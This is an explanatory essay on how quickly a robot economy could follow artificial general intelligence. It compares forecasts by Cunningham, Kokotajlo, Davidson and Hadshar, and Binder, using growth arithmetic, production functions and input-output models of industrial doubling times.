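# How quickly a robot economy could follow artificial general intelligence

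## Why AI that can do any job would still need robots

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. Much of that work is physical, such as cleaning, driving, nursing and repair. An AI with the judgement of a skilled electrician would still need a machine to pull the cable, and somebody would have to build that machine. A robot economy, in which machines do most physical work as well as most desk work, would therefore arrive some time after capable software. Economists' and AI researchers' estimates of the delay range from practically nothing to several decades.

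A robot economy would take time to follow artificial general intelligence because robots take longer to build than software takes to copy. A company that has trained an AI model can copy it to another computer in minutes, and can run as many copies as it has chips for. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, that production would lag even if robots' abilities jumped overnight, since workers must still assemble each machine from motors, gears and sensors.

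AI chips also have to be manufactured, but factories make far more of them than humanoid robots. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay on the economics of AI, Cunningham (2026) supposes a starting stock of 100 million human-equivalent AIs, about one for each high-end AI chip likely to exist in 2030, counted in units of Nvidia's H100. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

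### How much work needs a body

Surveys of American jobs give a rough measure of how much work is physical. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey* found that in 2025 workers spent 55.1% of the average workday standing. About 35% had jobs that exposed them to the outdoors, and 36% needed at least medium strength. The Bureau also reported that in 2024, 56.1% of workers had to work in low postures, such as crouching or kneeling, and 26.7% had to drive. Software developers, by contrast, sit for 97.1% of their workday.

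A job can involve standing up without needing a body, so other researchers have asked which work people could do from home. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, ruled out occupations in which, for example, most people work outdoors every day or email use is rare. That left 37% of US jobs, which account for 46% of all wages. The share of jobs was lower in poorer countries. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* looked at the individual tasks that make up each occupation in a US government database, and used the language model GPT-4o to label them. About 34% of tasks were labeled remote. However, most occupations mix remote and non-remote tasks, and only 13% had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote.

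Those results differ partly because the studies had different purposes. Dingel and Neiman wrote in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic and counted what people could do from home in an emergency, whereas Epoch AI asked what an AI controlling a computer might take over. By either count, well over half of American jobs include something that software alone could not do.

These figures describe work as people do it now, though. Someone who walks around a plant reading gauges has a physical job, but a few cheap cameras could make the walk unnecessary. The share of work that needs a person on site today is better read as an upper limit on the share that would need a robot.

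Nor would the robot have to look like a person. Denain and Rivière cover five kinds:

- humanoids
- quadrupeds, the four-legged machines that companies buy for inspection and security
- robotic arms, most common in car and electronics plants
- wheeled robots, most of which are vacuum cleaners at present
- drones

Self-driving vehicles, including excavators and cranes that steer themselves, also belong on the list. In the essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, expects an automated industry to use machines of many shapes and sizes. Some would have tools bolted directly to an arm, with no fingers. Humanoid robots have the advantage that stairs, doors and hand tools already fit them. Because these machines differ so much, a forecast of "a billion robots" is of little use unless it specifies the kind.

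### Two senses of AGI

Writers on the subject use "AGI" in two senses, and they part over physical work.

In the narrower sense, AGI can do every job that a person could do remotely by computer. AI researchers tend to use this sense because their definitions concern cognition. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score AI systems on ten equally weighted abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual processing. They deliberately exclude touch and motor skills because they want to measure mental ability rather than the quality of a system's sensors and motors. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes that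 definition and objects that it seems to exclude physical tasks such as locomotion.

In the wider sense, which Cunningham uses, AGI can do every job, including physical ones through a robot. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, likewise takes AGI to make all economically valuable work feasible with computing power. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, asks what would follow if AI could perform every cognitive task, and AI with advanced robots could perform every physical one. Roboticists sometimes use a separate name for the physical goal. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, uses "physical AGI" to mean a system that can solve unfamiliar problems in the physical world about as well as capable humans.

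How long a robot economy takes to follow AGI depends partly on how AGI is defined. Suppose that an AI can do every remote job in 2030, that the first robots able to do every physical job appear in 2036, and that factories have built enough of them to run most of the economy by 2042. On this timeline, the robot economy follows AGI by twelve years if AGI only has to do remote jobs, but by six if it has to do physical jobs as well.

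Cunningham's calculation assumes away the other half. It treats each AI as interchangeable with a human worker from the start, so any bottleneck still holding back production must mean, in Cunningham's words, that "we're still in the pre-AGI world". This is consistent, but it cannot show that the bottlenecks would be brief, because the calculation begins only after they are gone.

Public claims about AGI have the same ambiguity. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI "has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called the release the beginning of an AGI era. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither statement came with a definition or a test.

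One test of the narrower sense is the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best system's success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Those results predate GPT-6 Astra, so they do not show whether Huang and Brockman were right about remote work. Their claim is much harder to defend in the wider sense. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière judged that most humanoids could not yet do much useful work.

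### Three delays between AGI and a robot economy

Even writers who agree on a definition can talk past one another, because "how long would robots take?" covers three different delays.

The first delay is the time engineers, human or artificial, need to work out which robots to build and how to control them. Binder observes that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. Binder expects AGI in the narrower sense to supply the missing control, because an AI that had mastered every remote job, from mechanical engineering to animation, would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control needed to operate a machine. If that is right, AGI in the narrower sense would already have most of the abilities of AGI in the wider sense, and the first delay would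 be short.

The second delay is in manufacturing. Once a good design exists, companies have to build factories, train staff and find enough parts. To isolate this delay, Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks, and ask how fast ordinary human managers and workers could increase production. They mostly leave out robots helping to build more robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production.

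The third delay is in putting robots to use. Before a robot can do useful work, its owner has to fit it into a kitchen, a hospital ward or a building site, arrange for repairs, satisfy regulators and insurers, and reorganise the jobs of the people around it. Economists call the spread of a technology through an economy diffusion, and it can be slow. Cunningham considers a cautious reading of the historical record in which output takes 20 years to close half the gap between what a technology allows and what the economy produces. Binder thinks a few years of diffusion would matter little compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

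The three delays overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total wait. Engineers can improve a design while factories are expanding, and early buyers can learn how to use robots while later buyers wait for theirs. But one delay being short would not mean the others were short too. Even if factories could make ten million robots a year, those robots might not be able to rewire a house, and householders might not let them in.

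### Counting robots, and the income they earn

The fleet is the number of robots in existence, and annual production is the number made in a year. Each year the fleet grows by that year's production, minus the robots that wear out.

Forecasters usually describe growth of either kind by its doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. A fleet of 1 million robots that doubles every year reaches 2 million after one year, 32 million after five and 1.024 billion after ten. If it doubled every two years instead, it would reach only 32 million after ten years and would need twenty to pass a billion. A fleet that starts at *N* and doubles every *d* years reaches *N* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* years.

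Most of the robots would be built near the end. In the tenth year of the faster case, factories would have to deliver 512 million robots, as many as existed when the year began, and also replace the worn-out ones. Such a forecast therefore depends at least as much on how long the doubling can last as on how soon it starts.

Economists count robots as capital, meaning equipment that people produce in order to produce other things, like factories and computers. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes automation as the switch of a task from labour to capital, which happens once machines have improved enough, relative to workers, to do the task more cheaply. Farmers once threshed grain by hand, and now one combine harvester does the work of dozens. After AGI, this switch would cover a much wider range of tasks. An economy can always build more machines, but until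 now it has needed people to run them, and, as Binder stresses, factories can't make more people. If robots could do the work, industry could produce its own workforce.

The switch also changes who receives the income. The labour share is the fraction of total income paid as wages, for which Cunningham uses the conventional figure of two-thirds. The rest goes to the owners of capital. When a robot takes over a job, the money that used to pay a wage goes to the owners of the robot and its software. In Restrepo's analysis of an economy after AGI, the labour share converges to zero as computing power expands. Wages need not fall with the labour share, since a smaller share of a much larger total can still be a larger amount. But with a falling share, fast growth alone would not determine how households fare.

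### Three answers on timing

Some people believe, and some economic models assume for simplicity, that robots will be available in any number as soon as AGI exists. Cunningham's calculation relies on this assumption of *instant arrival*. Binder argues for a *multi-year build-up*, in which robots and the industry behind them would take roughly two to ten years to become a large part of the economy. Others expect a *multi-decade transition* because they think remaining bottlenecks would slow the change. Jones and Tonetti attribute such slowness to "weak links", essential tasks whose scarcity limits total output however abundant everything else becomes.

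## The case that robots would be available almost at once

Some economists assume that robots will be available in unlimited numbers as soon as AGI arrives, because a model with a single kind of labour is easier to work with than one that tracks minds and bodies separately. Few people expect this to happen, but the assumption can still be useful if the conclusion would hold without it. Some AI forecasters predict something close to it, with factories producing robots by the hundred million within a year or two. Because this is a forecast, it has to be right about how fast factories can produce robots.

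In a model of the long run, Restrepo makes an assumption similar to Cunningham's. The best-known forecaster who expects robots to follow AGI quickly is Daniel Kokotajlo. He is a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development.

### What happens if AI counts as labour

Cunningham aims to take the definition of AGI literally. If computers could do everything people can do, an economist could simply add them to the labour force. The draft starts with 100 million AIs in the United States and doubles their number every year, which Cunningham considers a cautious extrapolation of current trends.

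The next step uses the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for how labour and capital combine to make output:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour (people and AIs together) and *A* is the general level of productivity. The exponent on labour equals the labour share, two-thirds. Doubling *L* while everything else stays the same therefore multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. Cunningham's draft understates the argument by putting the increase at a third instead of 59% a year.

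Another simplification works in the opposite direction. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so if the number of AIs doubled from 100 million to 200 million in a year, total labour would grow by 37% that year, not 100%. The total would come close to doubling annually only after four or five years, once AIs greatly outnumbered people.

Capital would grow too, since people would save and invest part of the extra output. In the long run capital and output grow at the same rate in this model, which is possible only if both grow as fast as labour, so the economy doubles every year. Cunningham expects this "pretty soon". With conventional figures (capital worth three years of output, a fifth of output invested, 5% of capital wearing out each year) and labour doubling from the start, the economy would grow by about 60% in the first year, 73% in the fifth and 87% in the eighth.

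Cunningham also expects productivity to speed up. In a model that links productivity growth to growth in the number of researchers, increasing the growth rate of researchers from 5% to 100% a year would make productivity grow twenty times as fast. Land, energy and minerals would eventually set a limit.

This exercise is useful even to readers who doubt that robots would be available at once. Cunningham wrote it out of puzzlement at people who accept that AGI may come but expect fairly ordinary growth afterwards. For example, a Forecasting Research Institute survey asked experts about a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks and robots can navigate any home. By Cunningham's account, the experts thought this would add only 1.5% to GDP growth between 2025 and 2050, compared with slow AI progress. A five-year wait for robots could not explain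 so low a figure, because it would still leave fifteen years of very fast growth. Assuming that robots arrive at once therefore makes little difference over that period, and anyone who accepts the scenario but rejects the growth has to identify some other part of the model that is wrong.

### Why slow adoption might not help much

Cunningham argues that output would soar even if businesses took a very long time to adopt new technology. Suppose that actual output closes about 3.5% of its gap with potential output each year, a rate that would halve a fixed gap in 20 years. If potential output doubles annually, it reaches 32 times its starting level after five years. In the fifth year, 3.5% of the gap is more than the entire original economy, and actual output passes double its starting level.

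The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that potential output doubles from the first year. Under the production function, potential output grows more slowly than that while capital is still catching up. The table compares the doubling case with growth of 59% a year. All figures are multiples of initial output.

| Years after AGI | Potential output, doubling yearly | Actual output | Potential output, growing 59% a year | Actual output |
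|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.3 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 128 | 6.8 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 49 | 102 | 7.7 |

At the lower rate, output doubles after a little more than six years, about a year and a half later than in Cunningham's version. At either rate, a lag of this kind can keep actual output far below its potential (about a twenty-first of it in the doubling case), but the two soon grow equally fast.

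The calculation's main weakness is its assumption that an economy always absorbs the same fraction of the gap, however large the gap becomes. In the doubling case, actual output grows by 46% in the fifth year and 64% in the sixth. Households and firms would have to install equipment and reorganize work at an unprecedented pace, and enough equipment would have to be available. Even with a 20-year lag, the calculation assumes that robots are available as soon as someone is ready to use them.

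Cunningham gives a similar reply about regulation. Rules can hold output below its potential, but to keep growth at its usual pace they would have to become more restrictive every year, while the reward for evading them kept rising. This is a fair argument about the long run, but it is weaker for the first two or three years, when the gap between actual and potential output is still small.

### A billion robots in a year

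Kokotajlo's forecast starts from superintelligence (AI that far surpasses the best humans) rather than AGI. He has guessed that within about a year of superintelligence arriving, factories would be making humanoid robots at a rate of a billion a year, most of them considerably better than today's. He finds a faster pace easier to imagine than a slower one.

He starts from the Second World War, when, by his rough reading of the data, production of combat aircraft rose about tenfold in a year or two and then doubled annually. If people wanted humanoids as badly today as they wanted aircraft then, he thinks production might rise tenfold each year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years, without any help from AI.

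Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence would shorten this because it would need much less practice than human companies do. Given the records of firms such as Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Ford, it might plan the refit of existing factories in a week. The refit might take six months and yield a million robots a year. In response to the worry about bottlenecks, he says that SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as Blue Origin, although both face the same physical world, and concludes that good management must be able to overcome many physical constraints. He would also accept crude factory robots at first, which could stay plugged into the wall, work at half speed on fiddly jobs and wear out after a year.

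The estimate is roughly five years of work done at five times the speed, which takes one year. But the five-year figure already assumes faster growth than the wartime record it came from. If production rose tenfold in the first year and a half and then doubled each year, as aircraft production did, getting from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about fifteen years. A fivefold speed-up would cut that to three. The refitting example also falls short, reaching only a million robots a year after six months. To reach a billion within the year, production would have to rise another thousandfold in the next six months, doubling every 18 days.

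In September 2025 Kokotajlo gave a fuller account to Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He expects AI to learn to control robots extremely quickly, but thinks making enough of them would be "more of a bottleneck". The company that owned the AI would buy car factories or partner with them, since cars and robots use similar parts and materials. It would want mining robots, construction robots and machine tools as well as humanoids, so that each round of building made the next one faster.

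Kokotajlo's account is most persuasive about the period before the robots are ready. The company would first hire millions of people, many with no construction experience, and the AI would watch through their phones and tell them where to put each part. On this view, a shortage of robots would not delay the first factories, because people would build them.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a scenario in which a million superintelligences speed up the conversion of factories about fivefold, though they call themselves "very uncertain" about that number. They also give a reason to think industry could reproduce itself quickly. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 cars a year, with a total weight of about 1.5 million tons, while the plant itself probably weighs well under a million tons. A factory can evidently produce more than its own weight in complicated machinery every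 year. But the comparison leaves out the mines, steelworks and chip plants that supply the factory, and a ton of cars is easier to make than a ton of precision machine tools.

Even in the AI 2027 scenario, most of the economy is not automated until about 2029, more than a year after superintelligence arrives, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, is slower because it recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and strictly limit robot production in the meantime. Its economic model still projects that world output will grow roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or 70% a year.

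### The argument that other forecasts are too slow

Other people think even fairly aggressive forecasts underestimate what superintelligence could do. They made much of this argument in the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay by the research group Forethought. The essay predicts that AI-directed human labour will come first, then robot factories, then nanotechnology. It argues that companies would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even after engineers had perfected one.

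One commenter called *The Industrial Explosion* "systematically too slow". The essay uses biology to estimate the fastest rate at which machines might copy themselves. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so it treats days or weeks as the likely limit. The commenter objected that evolution does not find the best possible design, and that nobody would take a cheetah's speed as the maximum for a vehicle. One author agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term, but added that a fruit fly may be too simple for a fair comparison, because the machines would have to rebuild an entire economy as well as copy themselves.

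Another commenter argued that superintelligence would learn more from each robot it built, so costs would fall faster than they do for human engineers. The author instead expected a large one-off gain, after which costs would fall along the usual curve.

These exchanges are mostly about how capable the AI is. The essay assumes plenty of AI workers as good as the best humans but none better, whereas its critics have much stronger AI in mind. The author also pointed out that the essay errs towards speed by assuming that the economy reinvests all of its output, compared with about 20% today. At today's rate, the robots would multiply five times more slowly.

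Energy may set a limit that intelligence alone could not remove quickly. Another commenter noted that a solar panel takes one to four years to collect as much energy as its manufacture uses. With present technology, a factory that ran only on solar power and had to make the panels for its successor could not double faster than that. Others replied that fusion or better panels might remove the limit, since duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, doubles in days. Duckweed shows that faster doubling is physically possible, but we can learn little from it about what an industry could build in its first year.

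### Minds without bodies

Cunningham's 100 million workers are computer chips. A chip can do the thinking for a plumber or a nurse, but it can't hold a wrench or lift a patient. At the 2025 rate of about 16,000 humanoid robots a year, building one for each chip would take more than 6,000 years. At a hundred times that rate, it would still take about sixty years, and the number of AIs would have doubled many times by then. Many AIs would do desk work and need no robot, and one robot could serve several AIs in turn. But a model that adds every chip to the labour force as a complete worker assumes that any robot it needs is already available.

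Even if this objection is right, the long-run growth rate stays the same as long as robots can multiply as quickly as chips. If robots arrive five years late and then double every year, output follows the same path five years later, so the economy at any given date is much smaller than it would have been without the delay. If robots doubled only every three years, and AI could not substitute for them, long-run growth would be closer to 26% a year. Cunningham's doubling time comes from trends in computing, so it is not evidence of how quickly robots could multiply. Binder provides some evidence, estimating from US industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

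Without robots, AI can raise output only so far in the first few years, because physical work stays scarce. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, model an economy between 2026 and 2030 in which AI automates only cognitive work. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it is about a quarter of the 59% that comes from doubling a workforce that can do every kind of work.

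Wages for physical work could rise at first, rather than fall as they do in Cunningham's production function. There, AIs compete with every worker from the start, and each doubling of labour cuts the wage by about 21% until capital or productivity catches up. If AI could do only the thinking, it would compete with desk workers, while manual workers would become more valuable because every new factory would need them. *The Industrial Explosion* accepts that pay for physical work might rise at this stage, though this is less clear if many former office workers sought the same jobs. Kokotajlo's forecast also suggests higher wages, because a company hiring millions of people to build its first robot factories would have to pay enough to draw them away from other jobs.

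## The case for a build-up over several years

People who expect a multi-year build-up agree that robots could eventually make more robots. They think the early rounds would be slow because today's economy mostly produces services and consumer goods and has little capacity to make the machines that make other machines. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the build-up into stages and roughly estimates its speed. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts by Binder, works out the speed from US industrial statistics.

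The estimates in all three start from the point when AI can control robots well enough to do physical work, so they concern AGI in the wider sense. If engineers needed more time to reach that point, the wait for a robot economy would be longer.

### From directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical production to speed up later than AI itself, because thinking is easier to automate than handling objects. AI research, for example, involves a narrower range of tasks than physical work and happens entirely on computers. Office workers also produce documents and meeting notes that AI can learn from, whereas data on physical work is expensive to gather.

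They expect physical growth to be slower as well. They estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and that AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology may take one to four years to double. Companies also need longer to build a complex factory than to train an AI system, so a round of robots making robots takes longer than a round of AI improving AI.

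In the first of their three stages, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. As in Kokotajlo's account, an AI could watch them through their phones, advise each worker and coordinate large projects. The summary of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Davidson and Hadshar reach this estimate by multiplying three guesses: individual workers become twice as productive, better organisation makes firms three times as productive, and the number of manual workers doubles as AI takes over office jobs.

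Tenfold looks too high, because the largest factor rests on evidence that top firms are about three times as productive as the average, and better management could close only part of that gap. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder cites research that attributes about a third of the productivity differences between factories to management, research, information technology and workers' education. The rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement error.

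The second stage begins when robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar describe a group of factories whose machines make parts for other machines, so that together the factories can reproduce the whole group, rather than a single robot that assembles a copy of itself. Automation would be gradual, and people would keep the tasks at which they had the greatest advantage. Many of the first robots might be humanoids, and they might specialise in making more robots because that would pay best.

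The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things. Davidson and Hadshar reason that small objects are quicker to make, just as bacteria reproduce faster than large animals. A small object also has more surface area relative to its volume, so it can take in materials faster. Forethought's later podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* puts the stages in the same order but calls this one "atomically precise manufacturing". Nobody has built such machines, and the case for a build-up over several years does not depend on them.

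### How fast robots might double

The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that it could double in about a year with today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour.

One way to estimate the doubling time is to ask how quickly factories produce their own value in new equipment. In 2022 US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of capital (the essay prints both figures as billions), which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then adjust for labour costs and construction time, which would lengthen the doubling time, and for round-the-clock operation and better management, which would shorten it. They settle on a year or less. Even without these adjustments, the stock would double in about 1.4 years, rather than two, if new equipment went straight to work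 making more equipment.

The other way is to ask how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's productivity, could do the work of six American manual workers, who each earn about $40,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would earn back its cost in five months. But that price assumes the manufacturer can spread the cost of its factory over many years. If the factory normally takes ten years to pay off and production has to double every year, the factory's share of the robot's price rises tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar think the problem fades at a doubling time of about two years. They then subtract the cost of human engineers and managers, which brings their estimate back to roughly one year, though they put less weight on this method.

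The main text of their essay gives a figure of "on the order of a year", but the appendix concludes that early doublings would probably take "a few years, rather than months or decades". The longer figure fits their historical examples better, since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years while demand was strong.

They also expect the robot fleet to double faster over time. If manufacturers learned to make robots with half the effort, the fleet could grow twice as fast. In most industries for which they found data, production had to double between one and ten times before costs halved. For the economy as a whole, it had to double about three times. They guess that robot production would have to double between one and five times.

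Small differences in this guess can change the timeline by years. Suppose that the first doublings take a year each, and that every three doublings cut the time in half. The first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. All the doublings, however many there were, would fit into six years. If it took five doublings to cut the time in half, the limit would be ten years. No real industry can grow infinitely fast, so at some point physical limits, rather than learning, would set the pace of growth.

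Davidson and Hadshar take the doubling times of fruit flies and rats as a rough guide to those limits, and check whether robots could double that fast before they ran out of energy. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids at 100 watts each, about a billion times as many as manufacturers have ever made. By the time there were that many, the slowest learning rate would have reduced the doubling time to a few days, the middle rate to a few hours, and the fastest to less than a second. The last result is absurd, which is a good reason not to trust a learning curve that far beyond the data.

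### What an economy needs to copy itself

Binder starts from the input-output table, a record of what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, gives the electricity, ore and machining that smelters buy for each dollar of aluminium they sell. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables covering about 400 industries. The latest full set is for 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns.

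Binder recounts that the economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His prediction was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then adopted the method to study how fast industry could rearm.

These tables make it possible to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests everything. For example, in an economy whose only product is a machine that makes machines, $100 million of machines might produce $90 million of new ones a year. Producers use up $20 million of these as parts and materials, and $10 million replace worn-out machines. The remaining $60 million adds to the stock, which grows by 60% a year.

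A real economy has hundreds of products, and each industry needs the others. If steelmaking grew more slowly than machine-building, the machine-builders would soon run out of steel. The fastest steady growth is therefore a rate that every industry can keep up together:

*x* = *Mx* + *Wx* + *gCx*

In this equation, *x* is a list of every industry's yearly output. For each dollar of an industry's output, *M* gives the materials and services it uses up, *W* the replacements for its worn-out capital, and *C* the capital it needs. The growth rate is *g*, so *gCx* is the new capital that lets every industry expand at that rate. Nothing is left for households or exports. For any set of tables *M*, *W* and *C*, only one value of *g*, the von Neumann growth rate, lets every industry have a positive output. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain this rate.

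Ordinary input-output tables don't include robots, so Binder adds one industry that makes robots and another that sells computing power. Binder then charges every other industry for enough robots and computing power to replace its workers.

### Why the answer is about a year

With free labour and today's operating hours, Binder calculates a continuously compounded growth rate of 0.61 a year. At that rate the economy would grow 84% in one year and double in 1.1 years. The table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds costs and delays. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

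| Doubling time in years | Today's operating hours | Round-the-clock shifts | Every hour of the week, no downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing power at Binder's estimated cost | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Twice as much capital for mining and drilling | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in construction and installation | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. Robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than people, but machines would still have to cool down and cutting tools would still wear out.

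The economy could grow so much faster partly because businesses would have a reason to invest more. Today, most investment only replaces worn-out capital, because there would be nobody to staff extra factories.

The mix of industries would also be very different. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of US output now to about 17% in the fastest-growing economy, construction from about 5% to almost 20%, and basic metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%. Robots would account for only 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%. Binder warns against taking the exact shares literally, since prices would change as the economy did.

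Binder writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference, because those two shares are so small. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, however, tenfold costs lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at today's operating hours. The cost of the AI is especially uncertain. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes about a thousand trillion calculations a second, but the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

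Binder's tables for other rich countries give similar growth rates, so the result does not depend on something peculiar to American industry. Its agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker support than it looks, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method. Leontief's success with steel also supports the result only partly, because he was forecasting an economy five years ahead, while Binder applies the tables to one in which machinery has 16 times its present share.

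### Getting there from today's economy

An economy can grow at the von Neumann rate only once it has the right mix of industries, and the US economy is far from having that mix. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how long it would take to get there.

Binder begins with a simple model in which investors build a fully automated sector alongside the existing economy. Let *K* be the automated sector's capital, *Y* the output of the existing economy, which stays constant, and *f* the fraction of *Y* that investors put into the new sector each year. The automated sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital also grows by itself at the von Neumann rate *g*. The yearly change in its capital is

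*K*′ = *gK* + *fY*

Starting from nothing, the sector has capital of (*fY*/*g*) × (*e*^(*gt*) − 1) after *t* years. Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If each dollar of yearly output needs *v* dollars of capital, this happens when *K* = *vY*. Putting the two together gives the time to the first doubling:

*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gv*/*f*)

Suppose *g* is 0.6 and *v* is 3, which is roughly its value in the US economy today. About 13% of US output goes into physical capital such as buildings and equipment. If all of that went to the automated sector, output would double in 4.5 years, which Binder rounds to five. If investors put in only 0.1% of output, doubling would take about 12.5 years. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 therefore delays the first doubling by only eight years, because the automated sector soon funds most of its own growth.

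The result is more sensitive to *g*. With 13% invested, halving the growth rate to 0.3 lengthens the wait from 4.5 years to almost seven. Binder's choice of *v* is cautious. A sector that grows at 60% a year by reinvesting everything must produce at least 60 cents a year for each dollar of capital, so it cannot need three dollars of capital per dollar of output. The largest value of *v* consistent with that growth rate is about 1.7, which shortens the time to the first doubling to 3.6 years.

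The formula is also too optimistic because it treats all investment as interchangeable. Much of that 13% is houses and other buildings, and a housebuilder can't supply machine tools. Binder's fuller model avoids this by following 71 industries separately. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much each industry should produce and invest, while household consumption, net exports and production methods stay as they are now.

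The planner's final goal matters little for most of the build-up. If the goal is to make a huge number of shoes in the distant future, the quickest way is to spend most of the time building up the industries that grow fastest together, then switch to shoes near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem because the strategy is like taking a motorway for a long journey even if neither end is close to it.

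Binder measures progress mainly by utilities, the sector that includes electricity, because everything else needs energy.

| Years until utilities reach | Free labour, today's hours | Robots and computing at cost, today's hours | Robots and computing at cost, round-the-clock shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's output | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Four times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

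Machinery and basic metals double within months because their initial output is so small. Utilities take the longest to double of the industries that matter most for growth, because they are already large and power plants need a lot of capital. The second doubling is much quicker than the first, and by the third the economy is growing at nearly its maximum rate.

These results make Davidson and Hadshar's first stage harder to believe. If energy supply takes two to four years to double even when a planner devotes all spare output to growth, physical output could not rise tenfold in a few years unless each product took far less energy to make than it does now.

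In this model, with round-the-clock shifts, the fleet of robots grows from almost nothing to more than 20 million in about the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. The economy needs far more capital in power plants, mines and factories than in robots, so robot production does not limit its growth.

The journalist Timothy Lee expects a slower increase. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he estimates that getting from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years. Part of the difference is that Lee includes the time needed to make the robots cheap and easy to repair, whereas Binder's planner starts with a finished $30,000 design.

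### Night shifts, building sites and old factories

Round-the-clock operation saves more time than anything else in the model, shortening the first doubling of utilities from 4.3 years to 2.4. But the model's planner runs every plant at night from the start, when there are hardly any robots, so people would have to work the extra shifts, as they did in wartime. Binder expects something like this, because rising prices for physical goods would encourage underused factories to produce more and might draw more people into them. It seems unlikely that every industry could do this at once, so 2.4 years is better read as a lower limit.

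Even that figure leaves out the delay between paying for a factory and opening it. Most factories take one to two years to build. Tesla's plant in Shanghai took 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish large projects in three to six months. The average delay is only about half the construction time, since builders use the last of the steel and concrete shortly before the factory opens.

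An average delay of half a year increases the time utilities take to double from 2.4 years to 4.1, and a full year's delay increases it to 5.6. Binder's estimate of about four years therefore assumes both quick construction and round-the-clock shifts. If a half-year delay also added 1.7 years at today's operating hours, the first doubling would take about six years.

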